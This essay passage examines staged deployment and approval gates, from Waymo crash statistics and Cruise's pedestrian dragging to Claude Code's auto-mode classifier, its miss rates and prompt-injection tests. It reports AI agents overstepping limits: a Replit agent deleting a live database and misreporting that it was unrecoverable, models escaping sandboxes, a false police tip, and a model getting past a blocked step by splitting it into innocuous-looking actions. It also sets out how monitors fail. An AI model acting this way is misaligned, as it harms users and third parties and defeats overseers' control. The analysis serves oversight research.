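The 65,000 driverless miles were far too few to establish an injury rate. By the end of March 2026, Waymo had driven 220.6 million. Waymo's *Safety Impact* compares the crashes in those miles with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same places. In June, Waymo (2026) announced 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 82 per cent fewer with any injury, and 82 per cent fewer in which an airbag deployed. These figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

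The figure for serious injuries is based on about three crashes, compared with the 50 expected from the benchmark. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be from roughly 83 to 99 per cent. Deaths are rarer still, and even this distance is less than the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock calculated a convincing test would require.

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that American regulators require of every operator. The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes and estimated mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, on similar roads and excluding freeways. Waymo weights this benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because about 32 per cent of them are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 73 per cent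 instead of 82.

The benchmarks vary much more between cities than Waymo's own results do.

| City | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.57 | 2.03 | 72% |
| San Francisco | 0.70 | 7.25 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.91 | 2.42 | 62% |
| Austin | 0.70 | 3.35 | 79% |
| Atlanta | 0.93 | 6.60 | 86% |

Either the software handles San Francisco's streets almost as easily as Phoenix's, or the method overstates how often people crash in San Francisco. The overall conclusion holds either way, because Waymo's injury rate would be 65 per cent lower than the human rate even if the Phoenix benchmark, the lowest of the five, applied everywhere.

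A fairer comparison might leave out drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive, and that the present mix of drivers is the right standard for judging the effect on current roads. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an insurance study that partly addresses the objection. The study compared liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with those of all drivers and of people driving the newest vehicles. Injury claims were 92 per cent lower than for all drivers and 90 per cent lower than for the newest vehicles. Claims data don't depend on police reports, so the agreement between the two methods is reassuring, although the reinsurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo.

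The benchmark also doesn't account for time of day, although people crash more often late at night, and the comparison includes no city with much snow. Analysts caution that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). This restriction is a result of staging, since Waymo decides where its cars may go, and the comparison applies only to those places.

The reduction also varied by crash type. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96 per cent rarer than the benchmark, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48 per cent rarer. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for all American driverless operators with the human mix. Because it doesn't use mileage, it can't show whether driverless cars crash less, but its results are consistent with an earlier Waymo study, in which crashes at junctions fell the most.

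### Cruise's promotion and demotion

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had also gone through simulation, supervised driving and limited driverless service. In August 2023, California allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October, a human driver there hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but struck her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, causing severe injuries.

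Cruise later commissioned a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. According to the review, the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Pulling over is a sensible precaution after a minor bump, but here it caused part of the harm. Moving off after hitting something is a good example of a higher-order action because it takes a second, seldom matters and can be irreversible. Cruise issued a recall that changed the software to keep the car still after certain crashes. A stricter gate would require a remote operator to look at the cameras before the car moved.

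California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, it said, the company had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days later and resumed driving in 2024 with people behind the wheel. Cruise also admitted to giving federal investigators a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

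The demotion worked, but it came only after a severe injury and a three-week delay, and it depended on information that the company controlled. A clinic that relies on its software supplier to report the agent's errors has the same weakness. The accident exposed a fault present in every car in the fleet, even though it would barely have changed a crash rate averaged over millions of miles.

### UN rules on simulation evidence

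Companies can safely study accidents like Cruise's only with dummies or in simulation, so regulators have to decide how far to trust simulated results. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep their lane without the driver's attention, accepts simulation as evidence, especially for situations that are hard to create on a track or a public road. The manufacturer must show what the simulator can represent, that it is valid for the scenario in question, and that its results correlate with physical tests. Simulation can't replace the physical tests the regulation requires.

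These conditions address simulator errors that would go unnoticed however many simulated runs succeeded. They don't fully solve the problem, because a manufacturer can compare the simulator with reality only in situations it can also stage physically. A simulator may reproduce hard braking perfectly but leave out the case of a pedestrian thrown from another car. UN guidelines for assessing automated driving therefore combine simulation with track tests, road tests, an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring after release.

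The United States doesn't apply UN vehicle regulations, so they didn't bind Waymo or Cruise there. UN member countries have been working on a broader regulation for driverless vehicles, and manufacturers need to check which text is in force in each market.

### How much the staging contributes

MASAI is the only randomised trial among these studies, but it randomised the use of AI in reading mammograms, so it can't show whether the software would have done worse if the hospitals had skipped the earlier tests. Waymo's figures compare a staged system with human drivers, and no company has put an unstaged fleet on the road for comparison. The low crash rates could be due to the gradual expansion, to the choice of easier roads, or to good engineering that would have kept crashes low without staging.

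Published results also overrepresent systems that passed their trials. A model that never passes its silent trial has no clinical outcomes to publish. Staging is meant to keep bad systems out, but this leaves few records of the harm they would have done. Cruise is the main exception. It went through much the same stages as Waymo, in the same city and under the same regulators, so the sequence alone doesn't make a system safe.

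The best direct estimates concern single stages. If Waymo's simulations are right, safety drivers prevented 29 of 47 contacts. The silent trial in Toronto kept doctors from using a model that classified every kidney as obstructed, although they would probably have noticed such an obvious fault within days. A fault affecting one kidney in 20 would have been more dangerous in live use and harder to find in a silent trial of 523 images.

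Hospitals could measure the effect of staging more directly without exposing anyone to an untested system. A group of hospitals about to adopt the same software could randomly assign each site a silent trial of either one month or six, then compare the errors that reach patients in the first year of live use.

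## Field evidence from software agents

Coding agents can supply far more evidence about approval than cars or hospital software, because they can log every request for approval and the user's answer. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, whose agent Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic sells Claude Code and did most of the analysis itself, so its comparisons with other ways of working need more scrutiny than its counts.

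### Rules, then a person or a classifier

Claude Code first applies fixed rules that forbid an action or always require a person's approval, according to Anthropic's documentation. In automatic approval mode, or auto mode, it then allows actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, and actions the user has chosen to allow, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. It also allows edits to files inside the project, because programmers can review and reverse them. Everything else, including most commands, goes to a classifier, a second language model that allows or blocks the action. In manual mode, the user gets a prompt and clicks yes or no.

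The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. The agent therefore can't persuade it to make a bad decision, and instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page don't reach it. If it blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the decision goes back to a person.

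The default block rules cover irreversible loss, such as mass deletion, and attempts by the agent to switch off logging or change its own permissions. A clinic could use the same order of checks for its records agent. A rule would block the deletion of any file that contains an allergy note, the agent could read files freely, and a person or classifier would check merges.

### Two explanations for a high approval rate

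Anthropic's description of auto mode reports that users approved 93 per cent of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97 per cent. Rates this high suggest either that the agent rarely proposes anything bad or that users rarely check what they are approving.

The approval rate can't distinguish between these explanations. Suppose users answer 100,000 prompts, 1,000 of them for harmful actions, and refuse 3,000. Attentive users might refuse 900 harmful actions and 2,100 harmless ones they didn't want. Inattentive users might refuse 100 harmful actions and 2,900 harmless ones. The approval rate is 97 per cent in both cases, but the attentive users approve 10 per cent of the harmful actions and the inattentive users approve 90 per cent.

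Anthropic suspects inattention, partly because users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This is some evidence of inattention, but a programmer may reject a safe plan because she wants a different design. The 97 per cent figure also excludes actions that triggered no prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off, and nearly half of active command-line users have written rules that allow some commands in advance. Many of these rules are broad enough to allow almost anything. These omissions could bias the rate in either direction, since users who have pre-approved routine commands are prompted mostly about doubtful ones, and the least careful users may see no prompts at all.

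Response times would help a little, since nobody can read a long command in half a second. An expert could also recheck a random sample of approved actions. The most direct test is to plant test items, as Weber and Taneja recommend.

Anthropic paid for such a test with 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Once in each coding session, the prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not really run. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45 per cent of unsafe requests even with the least informative screen, but half of the requests they saw were unsafe, so they had more reason to be suspicious.

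Testers refused about 17 per cent of prompts early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This is some of the best evidence that repeated approval wears down attention, which had been only a hypothesis in several studies. Part of the drop may occur because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. The testers were also working in a test environment, and programmers may be more careful when their own code is at risk.

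The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. Adding the testers' refusals would have raised the total only to 943, so a second check by a person who has stopped reading adds almost nothing. The testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (5 per cent), compared with 15 per cent of those it caught.

### How experience changes supervision

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, studied how people supervise Claude Code over time. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any prompts about 20 per cent of the time, and that by 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose, from about 5 per cent of turns among new users to about 9 per cent among experienced ones.

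Resilient Cyber sees this as a deliberate change of strategy, from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, is more skeptical and says that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both readings fit the figures. An interruption can stop an agent that is rewriting the wrong file, but it comes too late to prevent a deletion that takes a second.

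The figures also compare different people, and those who reach 750 sessions probably like the product. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the Greek Courier's repost of the study, includes Anthropic's caution that users may have been changing an inconvenient default, which at the time required them to approve each of Claude Code's actions. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, which could likewise mean that the agent improved or that staff paid less attention.

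The same study estimated that only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions were irreversible and that people supervised 73 per cent in some way, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026). An automatic tool classified the actions, so nobody had to read users' conversations. If the estimate is about right, requiring approval only for irreversible actions would interrupt a person about eight times in every 1,000 actions, few enough for her to consider each one properly. But the figure would exclude changes to access rights, which a clinic should also treat as higher-order. It is also unclear from these estimates whether people supervised the irreversible actions.

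### The classifier's errors

The classifier works in two stages to save time and computing power. A fast filter errs on the side of blocking, and a slower pass then reasons about whatever the filter flagged. Anthropic measured both stages on commands from its own staff and on invented attempts to leak data.

| What Anthropic measured | Cases | Fast filter | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary commands | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
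| Missed harms, real cases | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed harms, invented data leaks | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets through more than twice as many harmful actions. With only 52 real cases, the true missed-harm rate could be from about 8 to 30 per cent. Those cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the test can't include harms that everyone overlooked.

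Suppose 100 of every 100,000 commands that reach the classifier are harmful. At these rates, it would stop 83, miss 17 and block about 400 harmless commands, so about one block in six would be correct. A false alarm usually requires just one retry, but retries give a harmful command more chances to pass.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. Someone who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure with auto mode.

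To compare the two modes in real use, Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. A language model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manual sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto-mode sessions. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because users chose their own mode and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety systems had flagged 1 per cent of manual sessions and 3 per cent of auto-mode sessions, the rates among all sessions would be

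manual: 1% × 6.3% = 6.3 per 10,000

auto: 3% × 2.4% = 7.2 per 10,000,

and manual approval would be slightly safer. Auto-mode sessions may also contain more work. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, so a rate per action would be fairer than a rate per session.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar gate called Auto-review. Trajectory Labs, hired by Anthropic, tested both products on 72 scenarios in which outside content carried hidden instructions, running each scenario ten times. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19 per cent of the time with full access and 5.8 per cent with Auto-review, so the gate stopped about seven in ten of the attacks that would have succeeded. Attacks on three Claude models never succeeded in auto mode, but they succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the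 time without a gate. Almost all of Claude's advantage therefore came from the models, and the test gives little evidence about which gate is better. OpenAI has also updated Auto-review since the test. If each scenario is counted once, the absence of successful attacks on Claude in auto mode across 72 scenarios is still compatible with a true success rate of about 4 per cent.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, ran another outside test of the classifier with harder material. It inserted artificial attacks into recordings of real coding work and shared some of them so that Anthropic could improve the classifier. The missed-harm rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. That average includes attacks Anthropic had already seen, but on a separate set that Apollo kept secret, the new version still caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed.

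### Incidents with a missing or broken gate

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the software company Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly told him that he couldn't recover the data. There was no effective gate, because Lemkin's instruction was only text in a conversation and the software didn't stop the agent from changing live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, later announced that the company would automatically keep development and live databases apart, which gives the agent something like a sandbox where it can make mistakes.

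A year later, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a sandbox cut off from the internet when the models got out. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. As in Anthropic's hacking exercises, a test had led to real actions against a real company. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site, reports that OpenAI began its security response on 5 July, the day after an internal service that the models had been misusing became unstable and stopped. The case is unusually well documented because the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own investigations.

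The actions described in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, did much less damage. During tests and internal use, Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, obtained data that a site had restricted, and got around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

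In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, it submitted a form on a Philadelphia police site, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site's records marked the tip as spam and that it never reached the police. The police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days later. The task used live pages instead of copies, and apparently nobody had to approve the form before it was submitted.

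In another case, Claude should have stopped before submitting forms to a government site, but it submitted them. Apparently the software had no check to block the submission, so the final step depended on the model stopping by itself. In the cases where Claude got past a site's restrictions or the limits on its own tool, there was a check, but it failed. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", because the model looked for a way around an obstacle when it should have stopped.

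Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This prevents another false tip from a test, but copied websites are harder to keep realistic, and models may recognise them. The change also doesn't protect the public from agents that customers use on live sites.

### OpenAI's reviews between stages

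OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company moves whole models through stages, with the main protections changing at each one. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from research to staff use, and another before public release.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An environment without internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
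| Staff use | The internet, staff messages, source code and company infrastructure | The model's own training, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | Outside users' tasks and systems | The model's own training, classifiers and later investigation |

OpenAI isolates models during research because it doesn't yet trust training alone to prevent harm. Before staff may use a model outside the research environment, OpenAI tests whether the model evades restrictions and whether monitors can detect misconduct. Some of these tests replay records of staff using Codex. OpenAI also generally requires staff who use Codex to turn on Auto-review, which checks riskier actions before they run, even if the model has passed these tests.

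Internal use has already led to a model's demotion. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which OpenAI had made available for limited use inside the company. In one test, the model was told to share its results only on an internal channel. The benchmark's rules called for a public post, and the model spent an hour finding a way past the sandbox to make one. OpenAI quickly closed the post but could not undo the publication, because others had already seen the method, and six later record entries in the same public contest cited it.

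In another case, an automatic scanner blocked a step, and the model achieved the same end through a sequence of steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI's earlier tests had not revealed this behaviour. The company withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of the earlier tasks. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One of the misses was a command to stop every process the model could reach on a machine, which failed only because it timed out. Rating that miss as low severity is generous to the safeguards, since they did not cause the timeout.

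OpenAI restored limited access, but a configuration error let a research model reach the internet again on 20 September. Monitors detected it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work didn't stop for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Most of the September delay came before any such order, so the more important change may be that work now pauses automatically when a monitor detects internet access.

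The reviews have sometimes delayed models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when OpenAI needed more time to meet its safety standards, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Neither EconoTimes nor 日本時事新聞 mentions a maximum error rate for models. OpenAI employees make the decisions, overseen by a board committee. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to document their safety evidence before continuing any major reinforcement-learning run. It treats a complete safety case, like those used in aviation or nuclear power, as a goal that nobody has reached for AI.

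### Counting failures and prevented harms

These incidents can't be used to calculate a rate, because the reports don't include the number of similar actions that went well. The number of incidents also depends on who is counting. OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September. In November, California's attorney general sued the company over what he said were at least 80 cases of agents escaping from test environments. The two counts may use different definitions. A company that searches its logs thoroughly will also appear to have more accidents than one that doesn't. The Philadelphia police would never have noticed the false tip if Anthropic hadn't told them.

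Prevented harms are even harder to count. Anthropic describes three actions the classifier stopped inside the company: publishing an internal report on a public site, shutting down processes across about 2,000 computing units, and granting full administrative control when someone had asked for read-only access to billing. These are convincing examples of how a gate can prevent harm, but Anthropic doesn't state how many similar actions the classifier let through.

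Counting blocks doesn't solve the problem. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10 per cent of sessions include at least one block, which Anthropic offers as evidence that the classifier is doing real work. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, a session in which the classifier checks 26 harmless commands would have the same chance of a block:

1 − 0.996²⁶ ≈ 10 per cent.

A company could estimate how much harm its gate prevents by running a random sample of the blocked commands in a sandbox and counting how many would have done damage. It would also need a random sample of the allowed commands to estimate how much harm still gets through.
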